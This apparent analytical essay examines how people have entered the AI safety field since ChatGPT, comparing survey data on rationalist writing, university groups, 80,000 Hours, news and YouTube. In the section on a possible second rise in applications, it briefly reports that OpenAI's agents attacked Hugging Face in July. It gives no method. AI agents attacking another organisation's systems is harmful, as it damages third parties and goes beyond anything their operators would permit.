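A weaker technology job market could have pushed programmers towards funded fellowships. Meta and Amazon began large lay-offs in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a rise in applications that starts around then fits either cause equally well. If applications rose as fast among PhD students and people with secure jobs as among people who had recently lost their jobs, lay-offs would be a minor factor.

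AI tools have also made it easier to write an application, and LessWrong gives an idea of how large this effect can be on an open website. Lightcone Infrastructure reported in December 2025 that submissions of new content had more than tripled that year, although the number of users had not quite doubled, and that much of the new content broke the site's rules on AI-written text. Kairos said that many more of SPAR's latest applications were of lower quality, which fits the same pattern. MATS seems less affected. About nine in ten applicants passed its first screening for summer 2026, so obviously hopeless applications can't have been a large share unless that screening was very lenient. AI tools can't have contributed much to the growth before 2023, when few people had access to a good enough model.

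None of these alternative explanations accounts for the whole rise alone. Together, more programme places, the programmes' growing reputations and paid advertising could plausibly explain more than half of it, though the evidence doesn't support an exact share. The third premise is therefore wrong if "ChatGPT and the news" means people who saw a headline and applied.

### Indirect effects and the effect of using the models

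Publicity can increase applications even if no applicant mentions it. Coverage may persuade a university supervisor that AI safety is a respectable topic, or persuade a government to create jobs in it. Britain set up its institute within a year of ChatGPT's release, and on McAleese's count it has more technical staff than any other organisation founded since the release. A civil servant who applied to work there in 2024 might truthfully say they came because of a job advert, even if publicity had helped create the job.

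News coverage can also bring in applicants indirectly, through recommendations. If half of a course's applicants are recommended by someone else, one person reached by the news in 2023 may lead to several applications in later years. But recommendations can also increase without any news, because each round of students adds people who can recommend the course. BlueDot relied entirely on word of mouth at the start of 2023. Growth from either cause would look the same on an application form.

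Using a capable model is another, separate cause of the growth. A programmer who watches a model do part of their job may start to worry about AI without having read about its risks. The surge that Raemon described began before the warnings of March 2023, which is some evidence for this effect, although most people who tried ChatGPT that winter had also read about it. Since then, people have also begun to find the field through the models themselves. Lightcone Infrastructure estimated in December 2025 that hundreds to thousands of people were reaching LessWrong through language models every day, presumably after asking a chatbot about AI and following its suggestion.

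### Whether there was a second rise

Attention rose again in 2025, LessWrong's biggest year so far. Lightcone Infrastructure reported that the site had almost twice as many users as in previous years, and about 65% more visits and page views. *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* both came out that year.

MATS's next summer round, which closed in January 2026, just after that record year, is a rough test of whether attention quickly turns into applications. LessWrong's audience had nearly doubled, but applications to MATS clearly had not, however we adjust for its new application form.

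The most suggestive evidence for 2026 is the jump in SPAR's applications that Kairos reported around September. Some people may have applied because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Amodei's essay of 12 September probably came too late to have much effect on applications. Without knowing when the applications arrived, we cannot tell whether the attack increased them or SPAR was already heading for a record round.

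MATS could answer this more clearly from its own records. Its autumn round closed before the attack, and its winter round closed after OpenAI had published its report on the incident. If the attack brought people in, applications should have jumped in the winter round, mostly from people who had never applied before. Winter may attract more applicants than autumn anyway, so MATS would need to compare the jump with the usual difference between its rounds.

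## What counts as an entry route

BlueDot's question about how applicants found its course covers only one part of a person's path into AI safety. The questions in other surveys of newcomers are just as partial, yet people often quote the results as if they described the whole path. It helps to keep four points on the path apart:

1. First contact with AI risk or the community around it.
2. Persuasion, meaning whatever convinces someone that they should work on AI risk.
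3. Referral to a particular programme or job.
4. Admission, when a programme or employer takes them on.

Years can separate these points, and a different source may be responsible for each.

### What each survey question measures

Survey questions about first contact are usually about effective altruism, not AI. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, asked 217 people how they had first learned about "EA/EA-adjacent ideas". In the much larger EA Survey, the research group Rethink Priorities asks people where they first heard of effective altruism and lets them choose one answer. The answers to both questions may have nothing to do with AI. Catherine Brewer, who now makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, found 80,000 Hours while searching the internet for career advice before university. She became interested in AI safety later, while arguing with friends in Oxford's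 effective altruism group.

The EA Survey also asks what was important for getting involved, and lets people tick as many answers as they like. Their answers can refer to any of the four points. If someone ticks a friend, a book and 80,000 Hours, we can't tell which came first or which one convinced them.

A third approach is to ask for a short list of the biggest influences. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) describes a 2023 survey by Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS, BlueDot and many similar programmes. The team asked 329 people to name the four influences most important to their current career trajectory. Respondents had no list to choose from, so they could give answers such as "my partner" or "inherent curiosity". The team's 2020 survey asked for the four factors that most increased a person's "expected positive impact on the world" compared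 with their peers, and one respondent named medical school. Bergal calls the two surveys similar and may be paraphrasing the 2023 question, so it's unclear how much the wording changed.

The wording gets even looser when other people repeat the result. Bergal reports that 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* restates this as "over 60%" of people in the field citing a fieldbuilding project as one of the most important factors in how they chose their path. But some respondents were only *likely* to enter the field, and an influence on someone's career trajectory may have come well after they chose their path.

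Finally, "Where did you hear about this course?" is a question about referral, but even the answers to this simple question are hard to interpret. Many BlueDot applicants answered only "LinkedIn". The staff disagreed about what this meant, so they wrote to 125 of these applicants from the previous three months. Jones (2024), in *What do applicants mean when they say they come from LinkedIn?*, reports that 51 replied: 26 had seen a post by someone other than BlueDot, 15 had seen an advert or one of BlueDot's own posts, six had come across the course in some other way and four couldn't remember. "LinkedIn" therefore covered both marketing, such as adverts, and referrals in the ordinary sense, such as posts by former students.

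None of these questions measures persuasion separately, although persuasion matters most for judging whether public media have replaced rationalist writing. Admission is easier to measure because programmes record whom they accept.

### Why the same people can look text-led or friend-led

Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey put several of these questions to the same people. One asked respondents to choose their three biggest influences from a list of 34 organisations, written works and discussion groups. The list had no entry for a friend or a mentor. On questions based on categories like these, books, blogs and other written works received 20–30% of the credit. Rose, who wrote up the results, also analysed an open question about top factors and counted specific people as a category. There, specific people received about 30% of the credit and written works about 15%. These are shares of credit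 among the influences he could categorise, not shares of respondents. Whether texts or friends look more influential therefore depends on whether the question allows respondents to name people.

Showing people a list changes their answers in other ways too. Local effective altruism groups came first, or tied for first, when people answered unprompted, but fourth or seventh when they answered from the list. Open Philanthropy rose from 13th or 15th place to first or second with the list. It was running the survey and knew who each respondent was, so Rose suggests mostly ignoring its high score. He also suspects that some people asked whether an organisation had helped them answered whether they liked it instead. But a list can also remind people of something they had forgotten, and Rose recommends giving the measures about equal weight.

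The results also depend on how the analyst classifies answers. When Rose sorted the answers about first contact, he had to decide how to count a friend's book recommendation. If the friend mentioned *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* in passing and the respondent loved it, Rose counted the novel and not the friend, a distinction he admits "may be ill-advised and inconsistent". By this rule, roughly 26% of respondents first heard of the ideas through a personal contact. Counting every case in which a personal contact played some part raises the figure to 36%.

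### Three careers under four questions

Bergal's post includes the career histories of several people in the field. The table shows how three of them would probably have answered each question.

| Question | Ryan Kidd, MATS | Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research | Adam Kaufman, Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did you first hear of AI risk? | Rationalist writing, at school | *Superintelligence*, in his first week at university | Unknown source, at an early age |
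| What was important for getting involved? | Rationalist writing, a student group, a book, a course, a workshop, MATS | *Superintelligence*, people already in the field, a grant, MATS | A student group, a retreat, MATS |
| What were your top four influences? | A student group, *The Precipice*, a workshop, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* | People already in the field, grants, MATS, advisers in the San Francisco Bay Area | A student group, a conversation at a retreat, an internship at Redwood (he named only three) |
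| Where did you hear about MATS? | Not stated | Not stated | Probably at the retreat |

The third row is the most reliable because it comes from the men themselves, who each told Bergal what had mattered most. The rest relies on summaries of their stories that Claude wrote and Bergal lightly edited.

Kidd read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* and LessWrong at school but didn't expect artificial general intelligence soon. He came back to the idea around 2020 through effective altruism, while helping to run a student group during his physics PhD. By his own account, *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about threats to humanity's survival, convinced him to work on AI. He then took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course and joined the MATS pilot. He would therefore count as a rationalist entrant if classified by first contact, but as an effective altruist if classified by top influence.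 He ranked the novel fourth among his influences, so a list of his top three would omit it. BlueDot Stories' *Why AI Safety Needs Founders* introduces him with a shorter version, in which he discovered effective altruism during his doctorate and changed career as a result. Both versions can be true, since the shorter one starts later.

Someone gave Hobbhahn *Superintelligence* in 2015, and he went on to do a master's degree and a PhD in machine learning to prepare for AI safety work, which suggests that he had made up his mind early. Yet the book isn't on his own list of what mattered most, which consists of people, grants, MATS and the funders who helped him start Apollo. If everyone answered like this, answers to a top-four question would reflect how people built their careers much more than what first drew them in.

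Kaufman already thought superintelligence would be frightening but assumed that nobody would build it in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined an AI Safety Fundamentals reading group, where he made most of his close friends. As language models improved, he came to see the problem as urgent. He applied to MATS after talking at a retreat to Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. He thinks the student group was probably necessary. On most questions about entry routes, he would be counted as coming through the group, with no record of what its members read or of the language models that were making him worry.

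Admission doesn't always fit the four points neatly. Hobbhahn founded the organisation he works for, and Kidd joined the MATS team after sending one of its organisers a document on how to improve the programme. Kidd also counts an unsuccessful application to the Center on Long-Term Risk among his influences, because applying introduced him to ideas he still uses.

All three men first heard of AI risk before ChatGPT, or very probably did. *My Journey Towards AI Safety Research* (Montoya, 2025) gives a more recent account. Montoya was a data scientist working on fraud prevention at Mercado Libre, a Latin American online marketplace, when he came across a video by Robert Miles. He began reading about AI safety research, found 80,000 Hours and through it effective altruism, and decided to change career. The video may have persuaded him without being his first contact with the subject, since he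 also writes that he had followed Anthropic closely and that its safety mission had "always resonated" with him. He hoped to complete the change in about two years and mentions no referral or admission. In June 2025 he was still only a possible future applicant, so his story gives limited support to the claim that videos bring people into the field.

### Sources that belong in several categories

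80,000 Hours is the hardest source to classify because it does so many things. Brewer found its website. Neel Nanda, who now works at Google DeepMind, had a call with one of its advisers in his second year at Cambridge, which persuaded him to try AI safety work without first being sure of it. It also has a podcast and makes videos under the name AI in Context. In the 2020 survey, Rose treated "Finding 80K online" and "80k Coaching" as the same influence, though he gave half the credit for coaching to the individual adviser. If people now discover 80,000 Hours through its videos but write only its name on a form, growth in video will be recorded as growth in career advice.

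Podcasts cause a similar problem. Rose counted podcast interviews with William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, as part of MacAskill's work. In the EA Survey, a person who first heard of the movement from one of those interviews could choose "podcast". Most people who chose "podcast" in 2020 named Sam Harris's, and Harris interviewed MacAskill that year. The same listener could therefore be evidence of an author's influence or of the influence of podcasts. An interview with Yudkowsky would raise the same difficulty for rationalist writing. Rose and the EA Survey also differed on how to classify a text, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which Rose counted separately and the survey included under LessWrong.

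A better record of each contact would list who made the content, what form it took and who passed it on. If a friend sends someone a YouTube interview with Yudkowsky, the entry would be "Yudkowsky, video, friend". Public media and rationalist writing would no longer be competing answers, and analysts could count both the friend and the video.

### Memory, delay and the people who left

People would misremember even if the questions were perfect. Four of the 51 people who replied to BlueDot could not recall where on LinkedIn they had seen a course they had applied to within the past three months. Questions about first contact are often about events much longer ago. People can also give inconsistent answers within a single survey. Rose looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about 20% named one organisation, work or group as a top factor but later preferred another that they had not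 listed as a top factor.

People can take years to go from first hearing about AI safety to working in it, which makes old routes look current. Open Philanthropy tried to survey people who had been influenced since mid-2017, but Rose found that on average they had first heard of the ideas in 2015. Nanda read the Harry Potter novel at 14 and at university still expected to go into finance, because AI safety seemed "kind of weird and vague". The robotics researcher Alex Irpan moved into AI safety in August 2024, but he had considered it three years earlier, before ChatGPT (Irpan 2024, *switching to ai safety*). His team then won a puzzle competition and had to write the next one. He spent all of 2022 on this and much of 2023 recovering.

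Some people move much faster. One reply to Bergal's post describes many people, including university students, who were doing useful work less than a year after getting engaged. Bergal thinks people now more often encounter AI safety directly, whereas before 2023 many more came to it through effective altruism. A survey of established staff will be slow to reflect such a change. In Rose's survey, for example, only about 2% of respondents had first heard of the ideas through a podcast, compared with about 7% in the 2020 EA Survey, and he attributes the gap to his sample containing fewer recent arrivals.

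Nearly all the published histories also come from people who stayed. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes the 2020 data as primarily "success stories", with very little about people who started towards this work and then turned away. Nonlinear, an organisation that interviewed eleven AI safety researchers about their careers, gives a similar warning about survivorship bias, and Bergal says she partly cherry-picked the histories in her collection. Suppose a video leads 100 people to apply for AI safety programmes and five are still in the field three years later, while a student group leads ten people to apply and five of them stay. The video would look ten times as important as the group in a survey of applicants, but the two would look equally important in a survey of staff.

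## Rationalist writing, career advice and university groups

In 2014, more people had discovered effective altruism through LessWrong than through any other source. By 2019, LessWrong's share had fallen by three-quarters, and personal contacts had overtaken it. Most of this change had happened three years before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't have caused it. It is harder to tell whether rationalist writing also became a less common route into AI safety, because the only long-running survey covers effective altruism as a whole.

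### LessWrong in the EA Survey

The 2024 EA Survey had 2,078 respondents. Its analysts warn that they can't check how representative the sample is, because nobody knows the movement's true make-up, and they suspect that the survey misses many less committed people. A third of respondents came to the survey from 80,000 Hours (18.5%) or the blog Astral Codex Ten (14.6%), which matters for the results below.

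Many of the respondents have no particular interest in AI. In Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, at least half wanted significant resources to go to each of the main causes, including mental health and climate change. Someone who gives to malaria charities and never plans to work on AI counts as much in this survey as a full-time alignment researcher.

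In 2014, 39.1% of respondents said they had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong. The figure had fallen to 9.6% by 2019 and to about 7% by 2024. The 2024 figure is an estimate from the separate figures for men (7.7%) and women (3.6%). The answer options have changed, so small differences mean little, but about nine-tenths of the fall had happened by 2019.

The change was already visible among new members in 2017. *EA Survey 2017 Series* ranks LessWrong and personal contact as the top sources among all members, whenever they joined. But the top five sources for people who joined that year did not include LessWrong. They were, in order, GiveWell, which recommends charities, books or blogs, 80,000 Hours, personal contact, and Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate part of their income.

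The share of respondents who said LessWrong was important for getting involved in effective altruism also fell early, from 44.1% in 2014 to around 20% in 2017, but then stopped falling. In 2014 this share was close to the share who had first heard of effective altruism there. By 2024, about three times as many people said LessWrong was important for getting involved as had first heard of effective altruism there. Most of the people LessWrong influences now seem to hear of the movement somewhere else first.

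Some of the fall in LessWrong's share may reflect who answers the survey. The 2014 survey had about 860 respondents, so the 39.1% who came from LessWrong were roughly 340 people, compared with about 130 in 2024. New members arriving by other routes would lower LessWrong's share but not this number, so many of the early arrivals must have left the movement or stopped taking the survey. If the 2014 survey circulated unusually widely on LessWrong, the 39.1% was too high.

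LessWrong readers can also enter AI safety without joining effective altruism. When Skyler ran LessWrong's 2023 survey, 28% of respondents said they considered themselves part of the movement, 35% said "sorta" and 37% said no. Those who said no would be unlikely to take the EA Survey, so rationalist writing could have kept more of its importance in AI safety than the EA Survey suggests.

### 80,000 Hours and Astral Codex Ten

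80,000 Hours grew the most as a place where people first heard of effective altruism. It was the first source for between 3% and 5% of EA Survey respondents in 2014 and 2015, 9.6% in 2019, 12.8% in 2020 and 15.8% in 2024. Among the newest members in 2024, the share was 24.6%.

Most of this rise also came before ChatGPT. The share of respondents who called 80,000 Hours important for getting involved rose from about 20% in 2014 to around 50% in 2020. It was 58% in 2022, according to 80,000 Hours, and 59.2% in 2024, so it hardly changed in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

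80,000 Hours also promotes the EA Survey to its own audience, which inflates its score. Excluding respondents who reached the 2024 survey through 80,000 Hours lowers its share of first contacts from 15.8% to 11.5% and moves it from second place to third. It is still the most common answer to the question about getting involved, at 53.2%.

The same check matters more for Astral Codex Ten, whose rising share is the main evidence against a general decline of rationalist writing. The share of respondents who first heard of effective altruism through the blog almost doubled, from 4.4% in 2022 to 8.4% in 2024. The 2024 figure drops to 4.6% if we exclude people who came to the survey from the blog.

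That correction probably goes too far. People who discovered effective altruism through Astral Codex Ten are more likely than most to still read it and see the survey link, so leaving them out understates the blog's influence. The 2022 figure may also have included similar readers. The true figure for 2024 is probably between 4.6% and 8.4%, which would allow for a modest rise but is far below LessWrong's 39.1% in 2014.

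80,000 Hours also surveyed its own users, and found in 2022 that 61% of respondents considered it the most influential effective altruism resource for their careers. This is weak evidence of its relative importance, since everyone who answered was already a user. But 59% said the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the Effective Altruism Forum and the main conferences, had also influenced their career plans. Asked about particular resources, 64% named the Forum and 44% the conferences. More people credited the Forum than the Centre, so some may not have known who ran it. Someone who arrives through career advice often goes on to read the same forums and meet the same people as everyone else.

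### Friends, podcasts and video

Personal contact was the most common first source in 2024, at 17.9%, down from about 22% in 2022. Of the 201 people who said who their contact was, 35% named a friend and 17% a family member. Local and university groups accounted for about 8% of first contacts, up from 3% in 2015, but that share has been flat in recent years.

Men and women also tend to discover effective altruism through different sources. About a quarter of women first heard of it from someone they knew, compared with 15% of men. Men were about twice as likely as women to have found it through LessWrong and nearly three times as likely to have found it through Astral Codex Ten.

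About 7% of respondents (136) came through podcasts, and half of these named Sam Harris's. Podcasts were most common among people who joined between 2015 and 2022 and less common among those who joined later. Only 2% of men and 0.4% of women came through videos other than TED talks. News coverage was even rarer. Of the 65 people who first heard of effective altruism through an article, three mentioned coverage of FTX or its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried.

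So public media had not replaced LessWrong as a way into effective altruism by 2024. The figures don't rule out such a change in AI safety, though, because someone who learned about AI risk from a YouTube video and went straight to a BlueDot course would have had little reason to take the survey.

### How people find LessWrong

LessWrong's surveys include a question about how people found the site, and the answers show whether new readers come from outside the rationalist community. The surveys are open to anyone, and the samples are small; Skyler received 558 responses in 2023 and 279 in 2024. Respondents are also unusually committed, and in 2023, 38% had read all or nearly all of Yudkowsky's Sequences.

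In 2023 the most common source was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, at 28.5%, followed by Astral Codex Ten or its predecessor, Slate Star Codex, at 16.3%. Many of those readers could have arrived while Yudkowsky was still writing the novel, so Skyler also looked separately at people who had been in the community for five years or less. The novel still came first, at 21.5%, followed by the blog at 18.5%. Search engines accounted for 8%. Only five people had come through favourable news coverage.

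The 2024 survey included only 42 people who had arrived in the previous year, after ChatGPT. Nine had come through Astral Codex Ten, eight through the Harry Potter novel, seven through another blog and three through a search engine. These numbers are too small to rank the routes, but rationalist fiction and blogs were clearly still bringing people to the site.

That is hard to reconcile with the moderators' accounts of early 2023, when so many people arrived to discuss AI that LessWrong tightened its rules. The newcomers may have left before the surveys or not taken them. Some may also have come through links and searches after reading about AI in the news, in which case the surveys would have recorded only the link or search. Both surveys also predate LessWrong's much larger growth in 2025. Only about 15% of respondents worked or studied in AI, so even a perfect survey of the site would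 mostly describe people outside the field.

### People working on catastrophic risks

Coefficient Giving's 2020 and 2023 surveys sampled a population much closer to the right one, because they covered people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. The 329 respondents in 2023 included staff at AI companies and policy and technical organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers.

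The table shows a selection of the most common answers to the 2023 open-ended question about people's top four influences, which Asya Bergal has published. Her team sorted the answers by hand, and she describes the categories as somewhat subjective.

| Influence | Share of respondents | People |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% | 38 |
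| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% | 37 |
| William MacAskill's writing | 5% | 17 |
| Peter Singer's writing | 4% | 14 |
| LessWrong | 4% | 12 |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 4% | 12 |
| Toby Ord's writing | 4% | 12 |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 3% | 9 |
| MATS | 2% | 6 |
| AI Safety Fundamentals online course | 2% | 5 |

We can't conclude from the table that reading matters less than university groups. The groups look far more important partly because they all share a row, while each author has their own. The six authors in the table received 101 mentions between them, compared with 82 for university groups. Some people will have named two authors, though, so this doesn't mean that more people credited a text than a group.

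Rationalist writing is also split across several rows, with 58 mentions in total for Yudkowsky, LessWrong and Scott Alexander. Between 11% and 18% of respondents named at least one of them, depending on how many people named more than one. The upper figure is slightly below the 20% for 80,000 Hours. Rationalist writing was therefore no longer the most common influence in this group, but it was still a major one.

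In the 2020 survey, Rose found that 80,000 Hours, effective altruism groups and Yudkowsky's works all scored highly on every measure he used. So did the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Future of Humanity Institute (Bostrom's former research institute at Oxford) and the works of Bostrom and Singer. LessWrong, the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, did well on some measures and worse on others. People in both surveys gave his writing more credit than the forum.

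The two surveys give no sign that university groups have become more important since 2020. The 25% for university groups is a share of people, each of whom could name four influences, while the 2020 figure of about 10%, for groups and discussion platforms together, is a share of all the credit on one of Rose's measures. If all 329 respondents gave four answers, university groups received about 6% of the answers. According to 80,000 Hours, the funder said privately that 80,000 Hours had influenced a similar proportion of people in both surveys.

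Neither survey can show what has happened since ChatGPT. Rose thinks that most of the influences he recorded took effect between 2015 and 2018. The other survey was done in 2023, but 80,000 Hours describes the respondents used in the comparison as coming from 2020 to 2022. Only six people named MATS, which had taken few fellows by then, and this also suggests that the answers reflect an earlier period. People who first became interested in 2023 would have had very little time to find a job or become known to a funder.

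Coefficient Giving also funds 80,000 Hours and many of the university groups. Respondents who knew this may have been more inclined to mention them.

### Why groups, advisers and friends persuade people

Reading can convince someone that AI is dangerous without making them consider working on the problem. Bergal speculates that programmes and events help with this. In her experience, many people follow the subject online in an abstract, detached way, and start seriously considering a career change once they spend time with others at a similar stage. She also thinks programmes and events don't have to be exceptionally good to work, unlike articles and videos.

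The careers she collected suggest how this happens. In one, a student went to a retreat in the San Francisco Bay Area for what he expected to be three days. He stayed for six weeks because someone he met there offered him a job helping to teach a machine-learning bootcamp at Redwood Research, and the teaching led to an internship. He could not have got that offer just by reading a book. In another, seven to ten students met every week in a Harvard dining hall to talk about threats to humanity's survival, and one of the regulars later led the university's AI safety group. That student had been given a copy of *The Precipice* on arriving at Harvard, so the book and the group probably reinforced each other.

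Advisers and friends also pass on information that newcomers lack. In a comment on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, a former organiser recalls a survey of people who had asked for help getting into the field. By the organiser's rough estimate, between 20% and 70% of them wanted something that already existed, so they only needed someone to tell them about it. A friend can do this in a sentence, and can also tell a newcomer that they in particular should apply, which an essayist can't do for each reader.

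The EA Survey has some evidence that personal contact is important. In 2024, 61% of highly engaged respondents said contact with other members had been important for getting involved, compared with 27% of the less engaged. For groups, the figures were 41% and 19%. Less engaged respondents were more likely to cite Astral Codex Ten, at 31% compared with 21% of the highly engaged.

These gaps are partly a result of involvement itself, because deeply involved people meet more members and go to more events. First contact is a fairer test, since it comes before any involvement, and there the gaps are in the same direction but smaller. Among the highly engaged, 19.9% first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew and 10.1% through a group, compared with 15.6% and 6.4% of the less engaged. Astral Codex Ten was the first contact for 5.4% of the highly engaged and 11.9% of the less engaged.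 Meeting someone in the movement seems to lead to deeper involvement than reading about it on a blog, though people who join student groups may differ from people who read blogs.

Selection also makes the effect of university groups hard to judge, because students at Oxford or Harvard might have found AI safety without a group. Rose offers some evidence against this. Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received between 40% and 55% of the credit that his respondents gave to all university groups, while other leading universities, such as Princeton and MIT, received very little. If talented students found the field regardless, respondents from Princeton should have had about as much reason to credit their group as those from Harvard. Part of the difference arose because some groups were newer than others, but Rose took it as a sign that groups could do more at the universities that lagged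 behind.

80,000 Hours says that groups such as Harvard's can greatly increase the number of students who enter AI safety, but that they easily fall apart without strong organisers. Most student organisers graduate within a few years, so a university that produces many entrants one year may produce none a few years later.

People close to the community can also put others off. Rose found that respondents were more likely to feel negatively about rationalist organisations and texts than about others, and more likely to say these had harmed them. The respondents had all stayed, so the true number put off must be higher. Some academics dislike the whole approach. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies how models work internally, told Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that it makes people suspicious, as they would be of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their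 religion". She objects to being recruited, so her criticism applies at least as much to an enthusiastic friend as to an essay.

### How these routes have changed since the surveys

Effective altruism used to lead people to AI in two steps. An analysis of earlier EA Survey data suggested that about 60% of longtermists, who prioritise humanity's long-term future and often AI risk, had previously favoured a different cause. Someone might have joined because of global poverty and changed their mind after years of conversations with other members.

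80,000 Hours made AI its main focus in 2025, so much of its audience no longer starts with another cause before reaching AI. This should bring people to AI safety faster. But one critic of the change pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum that a reader who would once have come for advice on malaria and later become interested in AI may now leave straight away.

80,000 Hours may also reach fewer people because it has cut its spending on digital adverts and YouTube sponsorships, after reviewing how much they achieved. The record 24.6% among the newest members in 2024 came while that spending was high. But about half of those who discovered effective altruism through 80,000 Hours did so without any active promotion, for instance by searching for ethical careers, so less advertising shouldn't affect them much.

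Student groups may matter less to newcomers than they did to the people Coefficient Giving surveyed. Undergraduates fell from 17.7% of EA Survey respondents in 2020 to 9.4% in 2024. Recent members got involved at an average age of about 28, up from about 25 among the earliest members. A 28-year-old with a job is unlikely to join a student reading group but could take an online course. These figures describe effective altruism, and AI safety may be attracting more students at the same time.

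Since then, surveys of the AI safety field have mostly asked other questions. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) reports what 38 people who run leading organisations in the field look for when hiring, and how they think applicants can build their skills. BlueDot's courses came up most often, followed by the Talos Fellowship, which trains people for AI policy work in Europe, and then MATS. The survey shows what employers respect, but not how their own staff first became interested in the field. The organisers of the Alignment Jam hackathons did ask 70 people a similar question, "what converted you", but in another comment on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, they offered to share the answers only privately.

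University departments may be becoming a separate route into AI safety. Saphra told Transformer that the subject is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science and that academia has no shortage of students. Doctoral students who take it up because their supervisor works on it could enter the field without joining a student group, speaking to a career adviser or reading LessWrong. Surveys that recruit through effective altruism and rationalist websites would probably miss them.

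## News, podcasts, YouTube and popular books

Some people who have entered AI safety since 2023 certainly first heard about AI risk from a newspaper, a podcast or a YouTube video, and not through LessWrong, a student group or a friend. A common account of the growth since ChatGPT is that most did, and then applied to a course. Whether this is right is unknown, because the makers of these media count views and subscribers, while programmes tend to ask applicants only where they heard of the programme.

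Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey is some evidence that the claim doesn't hold for people who entered earlier. Bergal lists more than two dozen common answers about top influences, each with at least five mentions. They include several authors and a blog by Holden Karnofsky, but no newspaper, podcast or YouTube channel. However, anyone who credited the 80,000 Hours Podcast was probably counted under 80,000 Hours. The list is also little evidence about people who arrived after ChatGPT.

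### News

News probably has the widest reach of these media, but it helps potential entrants the least. Readers of a story about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google learn that an expert is worried, but such stories rarely mention free courses or that someone with the reader's background could work on the problem.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) profiles John Sherman, the clearest case of an entrant who found AI safety through the press. Sherman had spent decades in television and video production in Baltimore and "didn't know anything about AI" until he came across Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME*. He now runs the AI Risk Network, a YouTube channel that tries to get ordinary families talking about AI risk.

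Sherman fits the claim well, since he entered the field after ChatGPT and a magazine article gave him the reason. But he went into communications, where he could use the skills he already had. A biologist equally convinced by the article would probably have needed a course, and then a project, before anyone hired them. The article was also written by Yudkowsky rather than a reporter, so Sherman is equally good evidence for the influence of rationalist writing.

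Ordinary coverage of AI seems to leave people more worried about other harms than about existential risk. Transformer cites a 2025 poll by Seismic in which existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, while job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance ranked relatively high. People who mainly fear for their jobs have little reason to look for a course on alignment.

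News could still be a source of entrants, because the field is so small. If 30 million people read about Hinton's resignation and one in 10,000 of them later entered AI safety, that would be 3,000 people, about as many as now work in it full-time by BlueDot's higher estimate. An opinion poll couldn't detect a group that small. A survey of entrants could, but the closest things to one are the EA Survey and LessWrong's surveys, which found hardly anyone who had come through news coverage.

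### YouTube

More people say YouTube brought them into the field, and most name Robert Miles. He explains technical alignment problems to a general audience on his own channel, and many of his viewers first saw him on Computerphile, a popular computer-science channel.

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to estimate how much attention different AI safety video-makers get for each dollar spent. As part of this, Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked best. Every one of them named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. (The post itself is a little more cautious and says "at least partially" because of them.)

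Abramovitch found nearly all of these people at Mox, a San Francisco venue, and at a social evening called Taco Tuesday, and he accepts that this biased the sample towards the city and its AI safety scene. Michaël Trazzi, who interviews safety researchers on his channel The Inside View, objected that Miles had been more or less the only "AI safety YouTuber" for eight years, so the question almost guaranteed the answer. This is a good reason not to treat the result as a measure of popularity, but it doesn't undermine the accounts of the three people who credited Miles with their careers. We don't know when those three started watching. Miles has made videos for about ten years, so they could easily have found him before ChatGPT.

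There is less evidence from people who changed direction recently. Montoya, the data scientist who described his career change in 2025, came across one of Miles's videos before he began reading safety research. Trazzi says he has met "quite a few people" from MATS and AI safety organisations who discovered the subject through his own podcast, but he said this while arguing that Abramovitch had rated his channel too low. Miles's mention of MATS in 2023, however, brought no immediate surge in applications.

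The audiences are much easier to document:

| Channel | Audience | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Miles AI Safety | about 530,000 hours of viewing over some ten years (estimate) | about $1 million in total (estimate) |
| Rational Animations | more views than any other channel Abramovitch and Chen compared | $4.4 million in total |
| Species | one video with 8 million views in three weeks | about $200,000 in total |
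| AI in Context | first video: 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours by December 2025 | about $126,000 for that video |

The first row is the least reliable. Abramovitch and Chen multiplied each video's length by its views and assumed people watched a third of it. Trazzi showed their first figure for his short videos was too low by a factor of about ten. The ranking also depends on the source. *Media channels*, a directory last updated in March 2026, calls Miles's channel the most popular in AI safety education, although Rational Animations had more views.

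Rational Animations makes animated films about clear thinking, altruism and humanity's future, especially AI safety. Some BlueDot applicants came from it. The figure for Species, which makes short documentaries about AI risk, comes from the Effective Altruism Forum post *Should other EA cause areas try to copy the recent success*.

AI in Context is the most useful of these channels for testing the claim, because 80,000 Hours created it partly to change people's careers. Chana Messinger and Aric Floyd announced the channel in *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* (2025), promising videos on the risks of advanced AI and "what people can do about them". The first video, released in July 2025, is a 34-minute retelling of *AI 2027* and had nearly two million views within a week. The second covers the episode in which Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, called itself MechaHitler. That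 video has passed three million views, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026).

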